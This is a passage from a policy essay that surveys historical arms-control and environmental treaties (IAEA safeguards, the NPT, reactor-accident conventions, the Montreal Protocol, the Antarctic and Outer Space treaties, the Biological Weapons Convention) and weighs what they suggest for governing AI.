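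The Baruch Plan's failure is strong evidence that a catastrophe is not enough to produce binding controls. A world war had just ended, and a single bomb had destroyed a city. Experts had written a detailed proposal, much of the public took it seriously, and the United States, the only country with the bomb, had adopted a version of it as policy. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the policy were both ready. But neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted a deal on any terms the other could accept.

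### An agency, a near-miss and a forecast

After that, governments built nuclear controls in smaller pieces. In December 1953, with the American monopoly gone, President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and keep watch over them. No accident or attack prompted the proposal. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. It owned no mines and ran no enrichment plants. At first it inspected mostly equipment and material that governments chose to place under its supervision, so it was close to what the consultants of 1946 had rejected, an agency that only policed. But it had engineers, lawyers and a governing board, and the Soviet Union was a member.

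The Cuban missile crisis began five years later, in October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. For thirteen days the two governments came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Two agreements followed this near-miss within a year. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, because an important message during the crisis had taken about half a day to arrive and be decoded. In August 1963 they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

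Diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the United States and Britain had proposed a partial ban in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis. The partial ban also avoided the dispute over inspections that had helped sink the Baruch Plan. Countries could detect explosions in the atmosphere from outside each other's borders, so nobody had to admit inspectors. Fallout was another shock behind the treaty. An American test in 1954 had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and researchers had since found radioactive strontium in children's milk teeth. It is hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the crisis and how much to the fallout.

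The governments that signed the treaty mostly kept to it, but it did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to explode more bombs underground than they had above ground. France and China refused to sign and kept testing above ground for years.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 had its origins before the crisis. Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously in 1961. The Option Space presents the crisis as the start of a sequence in which narrow agreements between two countries became the basis for broader ones, including the NPT. That account has some merit, since the two governments had learned that they could reach agreements with each other.

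A forecast was a major reason for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had them. China became the fifth country to test one in October 1964, which made the forecast easier to believe. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the NPT was an important anticipatory agreement.

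Under the treaty, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check all its nuclear material. Like the UN Charter, the treaty placed looser limits on the strongest countries than on the rest. This largely explains why the Americans and Soviets could agree on it, since both wanted fewer nuclear-armed countries and neither had to give up any weapons.

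Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty doesn't fully explain this, because American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build their own. Kennedy was also warning about what would happen if governments did nothing. A warning that people act on can look like a false alarm afterwards, which makes it hard to use as proof that foresight works.

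### How safeguards work

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards, and most of the work is accounting. Franck and colleagues had proposed something similar in 1945, "exact bookkeeping on the fate of each pound of uranium mined". A government first declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of its facilities. Operators record everything that enters or leaves each part of a plant, and periodically stop to measure what is there. Inspectors then compare the records with their own measurements and samples. They leave seals and cameras so they don't have to recount everything at the next visit.

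For each part of a plant, the inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, the gap would be zero. Real measurements have errors, so the inspectors check whether the gap is bigger than those errors can explain. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material that could go into a weapon quickly, the goal is to detect the loss within about a month.

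This is fairly easy at a power station, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. It is much harder at a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel to extract the plutonium. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants have to rely on more frequent measurements, cameras and a constant presence. These demands make the 1946 estimate of 300 inspectors for one enrichment plant seem more reasonable.

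When inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's board can report the country to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them. Punishment therefore still depends on politics, which is the problem Baruch raised in 1946.

### Two discoveries that changed the rules

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India had never joined the NPT, so it had not broken that treaty, but the test showed that exporters could unintentionally help a country build a bomb. Seven exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began meeting in London the next year and in 1978 published common rules on what to sell and on what conditions. The group started from a list of items that should trigger safeguards, which another committee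 of exporters had been working on since 1971.

India's 1974 nuclear test killed nobody but still changed policy within four years. It led to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which adopted export guidelines with no penalty for governments that ignored them. In 2008 the group granted India an exemption.

Iraq exposed a worse gap. It had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret weapons programme, part of it at the centre they had been visiting. Some of the work used calutrons, big electromagnetic machines for separating uranium. They were a Manhattan Project technology that most experts considered obsolete. Barnard and colleagues had warned that inspectors could not look intelligently for a factory whose working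 principle they had never heard of. The inspectors in Iraq knew how calutrons worked, but hardly anyone expected a government to use them.

The accounting had worked as designed. Inspectors could confirm that the material Iraq had declared was where Iraq said it was, but they had little means of looking for anything it had left out. The IAEA's board responded by approving the Additional Protocol in May 1997. A government that accepts the protocol must also declare its uranium mines, manufacture of enrichment equipment, exports of specialised items and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with a day's notice, and wipe surfaces there to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

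Iraq had not finished a bomb, so this too was a near miss, and the response took six years. The protocol binds only the governments that accept it, and about 140 have. Iran applied it for some years without ratifying it and stopped in 2021.

A similar system would be harder to build for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that nuclear programmes are easier to verify from outside, that governments can control the nuclear supply chain with fairly little disruption to industry, and that private companies do most AI development. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare it with the significant quantity, but nobody has an equivalent measure for an AI model, which a government or company could copy onto other machines.

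### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Reactor safety developed separately from weapons control. Its three famous accidents are unusually easy to compare because the same agency existed during all three.

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, which operators made worse, partly melted a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The Option Space describes the consequences as large and almost entirely American. A presidential commission led to reforms at the federal regulator, and by December the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shows managers how they compare with their peers. Other governments asked for documents and some sent observers, but none pressed for a treaty. The IAEA began offering safety reviews to countries that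 requested them, and in 1984 and 1985 it published non-binding guidelines, written by its experts, on how countries should warn neighbours about a release and help one another in an emergency.

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation, and the Soviet government admitted to an accident only after the Swedes pressed it. Fallout reached much of Europe, and the Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people in the first stage. They gave a full account in late August. By 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments had adopted two conventions at the IAEA. One obliges a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross a border, and the other sets out how countries ask for and give help.

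Five months is very fast for a treaty. The Option Space compares it with the landmine ban, which took fourteen months even with deliberately quick procedures, and the Law of the Sea convention, which took nine years. It gives most of the credit to the IAEA, which had technical experts and treaty drafters, and which the Soviet Union already trusted enough to belong to. The guidelines of 1984 and 1985, which followed an American accident that led to no treaty, also deserve some credit, because they gave the drafters a starting point and much of the treaties' text.

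The new law was also modest. Neither convention sets a penalty for breach or covers how to run a reactor safely. A government gives up little by promising to report an accident that its neighbours' instruments will detect anyway. Governments adopted a convention on reactor safety only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. The industry's response may have mattered as much. In 1989 the world's nuclear operators founded an association modelled on the American institute, with the same kind of peer inspection.

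In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The accident received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale. The IAEA was larger and more experienced than in 1986, but the action plan it produced had no legal force. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to the 1994 convention, but in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

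So neither the severity of an accident nor a capable agency guarantees a treaty. The outcomes most likely differed because of what was left to agree on. Chernobyl had revealed a missing rule that was cheap to adopt and that every neighbour of a nuclear country wanted. By the time of Fukushima, governments already had conventions on warning and assistance, and most of the damage was in Japan. The remaining proposals would have made other countries spend money on their own reactors, and they had opponents.

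### Nuclear treaties in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, observed that this left the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades, apart from a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By August the six months were up. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian daily Kommersant, reported that Russia had offered to keep the main limits, that the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, and that the two were not talking. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) reported that China was still resisting a three-way treaty in November, and pointed to China's smaller arsenal. That month, Blinova (2026)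 wrote in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, that the three countries' leaders had agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks and had repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war, though a statement of this kind does not limit any country's arsenal.

The NPT is still in force, but in May 2026 its members failed for the third time in a row to adopt a final document at their review conference, which is held about every five years. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the talks broke down after four weeks, largely over a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American delegates insisted on keeping the line. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on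 Iranian nuclear sites that were under IAEA safeguards. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who chaired the conference, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026) concluded in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that these conferences should stop focusing on regional disputes.

Countries without nuclear weapons found it easier to agree among themselves. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty that bans the weapons outright. The treaty's first review conference took place this year and ended with a joint declaration, as *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported on 5 December.

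Part of the difference between New START and the NPT is how long their drafters meant them to last. New START ran for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five, which the two governments used in 2021. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995, when relations between the great powers were unusually good, its members extended it indefinitely. Any member can still leave on three months' notice, as North Korea said it was doing in 2003. This May, the members could not agree on an eight-page document. If they had chosen another fixed term in 1995, they might by now have been arguing over whether to keep the treaty at all.

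## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

Members of the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, have agreed more easily than the NPT's members. They have tightened its limits several times, and nearly every country has joined. People who think governments can act before a disaster cite this treaty more than any other. But in 1985, while governments were working towards it, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Historians and participants still disagree about whether governments adopted the treaty out of foresight or out of alarm at this loss.

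The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy ozone. Manufacturers first sold CFCs around 1930 as a safe fluid for refrigerators, and later used them in spray cans, air conditioners and foam, and to clean electronic parts. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe to handle but also lets them last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that radiation there breaks the molecules apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom converts ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

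Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), which compares the ozone treaty with the 1997 climate treaty, cites a 1971 estimate that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

### From hypothesis to treaty

American consumers reacted before their government did. They cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to damage the stratosphere and endanger the public, so the agency did not have to prove harm. The EPA banned CFCs in nonessential aerosols in 1978. The ban cost little because pump sprays and other propellants were already available.

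Then the effort stalled. In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the limits to other uses, and DuPont, the world's largest producer, helped organise a trade association to resist. Ronald Reagan, who opposed new regulation, took office the next year. The science also began to seem less worrying. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that National Academy of Sciences reports in 1982 and 1983 lowered the estimate of likely ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. Most European governments, whose chemical companies had gained market share from the American ban, offered only voluntary codes.

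On 22 March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. It provided for research, monitoring and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. The governments asked the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) to continue work on a protocol that would limit CFCs, for adoption in 1987 if possible.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Richard Benedick, the treaty's chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee that American and Japanese satellite data had not revealed the drop because programmers had set their computers to reject readings that low as errors (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005).

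Formal negotiations on the protocol opened in December 1986, and UNEP's *Montreal Protocol Final Act* (1987) records the signing on 16 September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to halve their CFCs by 1998 and to freeze three halons from 1992. Halons are related chemicals that were used mainly to put out fires.

Scientists established the cause of the ozone hole only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. During the final negotiations in Montreal, an expedition was flying instruments through the Antarctic stratosphere. Its preliminary results came about two weeks after the signing and showed high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss so far. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, concluded that CFCs and halons were the cause. It also found that ozone had thinned by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere, where most people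 live. Sunstein lists the panel's report among the findings that helped prepare the way for the negotiations, but it came out six months after the treaty was signed.

### What the ozone hole changed

Benedick described the treaty as preventive action and "not a response to harmful developments or events". When the talks began, thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years if emissions stayed the same. The available measurements of ultraviolet light showed that less of it was reaching the ground. The Antarctic ozone hole was alarming, but most scientists considered it an anomaly that might have a natural cause. Benedick also insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, because doing so would have made the treaty easier for opponents to attack.

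Maxwell and Briscoe, however, call the ozone hole a political trigger, though not a scientific one, because a "hole" drew public attention as a declining trend never could have. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* likewise says that the discovery spurred governments on. Negotiations had been deadlocked but progressed after the discovery. In the spring of 1986, environmental groups called for immediate cuts, and the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. In 1987, the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan to seek an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half, and the virtual elimination of ozone-depleting chemicals.

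Several facts support Benedick's view. The plan for a protocol in 1987 predated the paper on the ozone hole by two months, and the United States had supported an international aerosol ban since 1983. When DuPont announced in September 1986 that it would accept limits, it did not mention Antarctica. It said that CFC production was growing again and that every model now predicted serious ozone loss if production grew fast for long enough. Public alarm was also milder than is usually claimed. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* cites an American poll from the winter after the signing, in which ozone ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems.

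But a discovery can influence officials and legislators even if the public doesn't list it among its worries. In 1985 American negotiators had warned that ozone might collapse suddenly, and European leaders had accused them of scaremongering. The ozone hole was a sudden collapse, whatever its cause. It showed that the models could badly underestimate ozone loss, which made waiting for better models harder to defend. Benedick's rule against exaggeration would have kept him from using an unexplained hole as proof, so the hole may have influenced the other negotiators more than it influenced his arguments.

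Governments would probably have signed some protocol without the ozone hole, but perhaps only an aerosol ban or a freeze, which was as far as the Europeans wanted to go. The Montreal Protocol was still an anticipatory agreement. Governments accepted costly cuts before anyone had shown that CFCs caused the hole, and when nobody could identify a person injured by ozone loss. The lack of identifiable victims made the hole a purer near-miss than thalidomide, and an exception to the pattern in which near-misses without visible harm leave people complacent.

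Evidence of actual damage had a clearer effect on the next agreement. In the Montreal Protocol, governments had agreed to cut CFCs by half, mainly as a precaution but partly because of the ozone hole. After the Ozone Trends Panel reported, they met in London in June 1990 and agreed to phase out CFCs entirely by 2000.

### When DuPont had substitutes

A rival explanation is that the treaty was easy because the largest producer already had a substitute to sell. Accounts of this contradict one another, partly because they use "substitute" for anything from a promising molecule to a product that a refrigerator factory could buy.

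Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont identified HFC-134a, which became the leading replacement for CFCs, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. But the company warned around then that every candidate had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs, and would need ten years of research. It stopped the work when the threat of regulation receded. In Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011), the historian Edward Parson says that DuPont repeated this assessment at an EPA workshop in 1986, having done no more research.

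DuPont was more hopeful in its statement that September. It said substitutes could be available in volume in about five years if the market or regulators provided a reason to develop them. The company had shifted toward regulation for the first time, though it supported only a cap on emissions rather than cuts. Maxwell and Briscoe think profit was a large part of the reason. Overcapacity had held down the price of ordinary CFCs for more than a decade, while the company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Few customers would pay that unless governments restricted the cheaper product. DuPont officials also expected strict American rules if they did nothing, and preferred a treaty that would bind their European competitors too.

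How DuPont behaved during the negotiations is harder to settle. Parson says that American producers "screamed bloody murder" about cuts of 50%. Benedick remembers American industry staying out of a late campaign within the administration to weaken the treaty, and then endorsing Reagan's position. Both accounts could be right if, as Maxwell and Briscoe suggest, DuPont disliked the cuts but feared domestic law more. On 4 March 1988, nearly six months after the signing, its chairman was still telling senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic reductions, in a letter that appears in *Du Pont*, a hostile case study of the company. Twenty days later, after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Even then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, the substitute HFC-134a still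 faced at least five years of safety tests.

Some European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough and wanted a treaty so that it could profit. Parson traces the story's appearance in print to a 1993 paper that relied on interviews with executives at Imperial Chemical Industries, DuPont's British rival. In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), the economist Dugoua tested the story by counting American patents that mentioned any of 14 possible CFC substitutes. The count was low and flat until 1987, then rose to several times its earlier level. Patents on a comparison group of industrial chemicals did not rise in the same way. She estimates that the treaty increased patents mentioning the substitutes by about 400% using her main method and about 135% using a more cautious one.

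Dugoua found that patenting rose gradually once the treaty created a market. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, it should have spiked. Patent counts are a crude measure of invention, and DuPont did file some applications shortly before the signing. Still, the evidence fits Parson's account better than the claim that companies had made a secret breakthrough. A treaty was conceivable because the molecules existed, and it then gave companies a reason to turn them into products. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, cautions against treating regulation as the only driver, because companies' control of the technology also gave them influence over what governments could realistically demand.

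### What the United States expected to gain

Reagan's officials disagreed about how strong a treaty to seek. The budget office was sceptical, while the EPA wanted deep cuts. Some opponents suggested that Americans could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and the ridicule that followed hurt their cause. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers hurt it more. It found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than controls would cost, even by industry's estimates of the cost. Benedick later called the study a major break. Reagan sided with the EPA. He had twice had skin cancer removed, and Dugoua notes that some people have attributed his decision partly to that.

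Sunstein reproduces the EPA's estimates from the time, which compare the treaty with the United States making the same cuts alone.

| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the United States (billions of 1985 dollars) | – | 21 | 21 |
| Expected ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
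| Expected ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States would gain about $65 for every dollar it spent cutting CFCs even if no other country acted, and about $170 if the others joined. Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does best by letting the others bear the cost. The United States still had a strong reason to want a treaty, because by 2100 growing use elsewhere would have cancelled nearly all the benefit of cutting alone.

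The benefits depend on very long forecasts. The EPA expected ozone loss to cause more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165, and analysts used a low discount rate, which gave those distant deaths considerable weight. A 1997 Canadian study, which Sunstein also uses, estimated that the treaty would prevent about 333,500 skin cancer deaths worldwide by 2060. The estimates are compatible because they cover different periods, but most of the EPA's benefit clearly lay far in the future. Even if the EPA had overestimated the treaty's benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the costs.

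Sunstein uses the same reasoning to explain why the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, since prominent studies had projected that it would cost Americans more than it gained them. Daniel Magraw, commenting on a 2008 version of *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, objected that the comparison plays down differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. But Sunstein's claim is mostly that governments acted on what they believed the treaties would cost them, and for ozone that belief was strong enough to persuade an administration that disliked regulation.

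### A treaty that governments could tighten

The 1985 Vienna Convention created a forum and a body of shared research before governments had to agree on numerical limits, though it looked weak at the time. The Montreal Protocol then set limits that were modest enough to sign and easy to strengthen, an approach often called start-and-strengthen. The first cut of 50% was a compromise between the 95% cut the Americans proposed and the freeze the Europeans wanted.

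Expert panels regularly review the science and the available technology, and members use the results to revise the protocol's limits. If members cannot reach consensus on faster cuts for a chemical already on the list, they can adopt them by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. The new schedule then binds every member without further ratification. No single country can block it, whereas any permanent member of the Security Council can block a change to the UN Charter. Adding a chemical to the list takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

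The Montreal Protocol's list of controlled chemicals has grown from 8 to more than 90. It now includes hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), replacements such as HFC-134a that don't deplete the ozone layer, because they warm the climate.

Dugoua argues that binding cuts led companies to invest in alternatives, which lowered the expected cost of further cuts and let governments agree to cuts they would have refused a few years before. Some companies stopped needing CFCs altogether. Electronics manufacturers had used them to clean circuit boards, and many switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to skip the step. AT&T helped develop a solvent from citrus fruit. These changes took away some of the most profitable business that DuPont had expected to keep.

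Countries outside the treaty could have undermined it by making CFCs for everyone else. The protocol therefore restricted trade with them in CFCs and products containing CFCs, and threatened to extend the restrictions to products made with CFCs but not containing them. A country that stayed out would lose access to its largest markets. The Kellogg-Briand Pact and most other treaties have had no such penalty for refusing to join.

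A threat was not enough to persuade poorer countries. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had used over 90% of its CFCs, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick that a rich man's problem called for a rich man's solution. The 1987 text gave developing countries ten extra years before their cuts began. The 1990 London meeting added the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for the switch to other chemicals. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) argues that, of the treaty's main features, this fund contributes the most to its success but gets the least attention.

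The rules have held, and world production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade. But there has been at least one serious breach. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there tightened enforcement.

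The ozone layer is recovering slowly, because CFCs can stay in the air for a century. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* reports current projections that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who doubt that AI could have a treaty like the Montreal Protocol usually point out that CFCs were easy to measure, few companies made them, and cheap substitutes existed.

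Compliance is harder to measure for AI than for CFCs. Treaty parties can count tonnes of CFCs, and instruments in one country can detect violations in another, as they did in 2018. Regulators can count the computing operations used to train an AI model, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed limit gradually allows more capable models than its drafters intended. Regulators also can't tell from computing power whether a government is using a model to run a hospital or to track its opponents.

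CFCs and frontier AI differ less in their number of producers than it appears. Fewer than six companies dominated CFC production, and France's environment secretary told Time that the producers were "a small club of countries". Frontier AI also has only a handful of developers, and they rely on a few makers of advanced chips. That could change quickly, since trained models are easy to copy.

The availability of cheap substitutes for CFCs is the most overstated difference between the ozone case and AI. In September 1987 nobody had a tested replacement for CFCs in most refrigerators and air conditioners, and the leading producer was still saying so the following spring. Governments set a deadline anyway, which led companies to develop the replacements. The lack of finished safety techniques is therefore a weak reason to delay binding rules on AI, at least where companies could plausibly invent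 what the rules require.

The harder problem is that some regulated parties would have to give up something they can't replace. DuPont could stop selling CFCs and sell a more expensive substitute to the same customers, and the United States expected to benefit on net even if it acted alone. For some AI harms, a safer model might replace a dangerous one, as HFC-134a replaced CFCs. But a ruler who wants AI soldiers and censors that never refuse an order would not accept a model that sometimes refuses.

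## Treaties that banned weapons or claims before they were used

Banning a weapon is a harder test of foresight than banning a refrigerant, because governments must give up military strength and usually get nothing in its place. Governments have still agreed to several such bans in peacetime, and people who hope for an early AI treaty often cite them. Most of the signatories gave up something they did not much want. The bans have still had some value, mainly because they closed off an option before any military had come to depend on it.

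### Antarctica and outer space

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine troops at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party trying to land. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. In 1948 a Chilean law professor, Julio Escudero, had suggested freezing the dispute, but the idea made no progress for a decade. Then twelve countries ran research stations in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme of 1957 and 1958, and found that they could work side by side. The same twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959.

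The Antarctic Treaty forbids military bases, military manoeuvres, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste in Antarctica. It neither recognises nor cancels earlier territorial claims, and it bans new ones while it is in force. Any government with a vote under the treaty can send observers to any station at any time. The Soviet Union accepted these inspections nearly thirty years before it let American inspectors into its missile bases.

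Countries agreed to the Antarctic Treaty mostly because little was at stake. Nobody knew of minerals worth mining under the ice, and no military needed a base there. Each superpower also feared that the other might build something anyway, and a ban would cost less than an arms race. The ban has held, even during the 1982 Falklands War, when Britain and Argentina kept the fighting north of the treaty area and both attended a meeting of treaty members that June.

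The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body, and from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. It permits spy satellites, conventional weapons in orbit, and missiles that only pass through space. Countries may visit one another's installations on the Moon after giving notice, but the treaty gives no one the right to inspect a satellite before launch.

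Governments already had some experience of the danger. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, which damaged several satellites and put out street lights in Hawaii. But the ban also required governments to give up little. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, and it is harder to control and less accurate than a missile in a silo. American officials had said publicly in 1962 that they had no plans to put a bomb in orbit.

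When the Soviet Union saw a use for orbit, it found a way around the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons there. From the mid-1960s it tested a system that would send a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had completed a full circuit, and the American government decided that this did not breach the treaty. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. No country is publicly known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit, but the treaty has rarely been tested by one that badly wanted to.

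### The Biological Weapons Convention

The law on germ warfare grew out of the response to poison gas, which killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade governments to use gas again, and at Poland's suggestion the negotiators added bacteriological weapons, which hardly anyone had used. Adding them showed foresight, but many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and the protocol did not ban making or storing the weapons.

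Japan, which had signed the 1925 Geneva Protocol but not ratified it, dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese cities during its war with China. Estimates of the dead from its germ warfare range from thousands to hundreds of thousands. The United States gave the scientists responsible immunity in return for their data, so for decades few people outside China knew much about what they had done, and the attacks created little pressure for a rule.

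The United States built its own biological arsenal after the war and had good reason to think the weapons worked. In secret trials in the Pacific during the 1960s, germs released from aircraft infected caged monkeys on barges many miles downwind. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon nevertheless announced that the country would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks, and confine itself to defensive research.

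The scandals behind Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons involved chemical weapons. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died in Utah near an army proving ground that had been testing nerve agent. The next year a nerve agent leak on Okinawa injured about two dozen Americans. Nixon kept the chemical weapons, though he promised not to use lethal ones first. As with thalidomide, public alarm about one danger helped pass a rule about another. Britain had also put forward a draft treaty on biological weapons in July 1969, so a proposal was ready.

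The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted to keep the ability to retaliate with germ weapons. Others, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, argued that these weapons added nothing to America's nuclear arsenal but could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on the same scale. Nixon seems to have agreed, since he told his speechwriter William Safire that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. A country that can rely on nuclear weapons gains if every country, including itself, gives up germ weapons.

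Nixon acted without waiting for the Soviet Union to reciprocate. In 1971 the Soviet government dropped its demand that one treaty cover both chemical and biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The ban depends on purpose because the same anthrax culture can be used to make a vaccine or a bomb.

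The convention imposed a clear duty but had weak enforcement. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto action, even when it is the one accused. The convention created no inspectors or agency. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections, and American officials thought the weapons had so little military value that cheating would hardly matter.

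They badly misjudged the Soviet government, which was enlarging its germ weapons programme as the convention came into force. From about 1973, Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and drugs, did much of the work. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about having stopped their own programme.

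In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. The United States accused it of breaking the convention, but nobody had the right to inspect the site. Meselson himself thought for years that the meat story was plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed he led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then a defector had described the programme to British intelligence, and President Yeltsin had admitted that it existed. Russia agreed in 1992 to let American and British experts visit, but the visits lapsed within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them.

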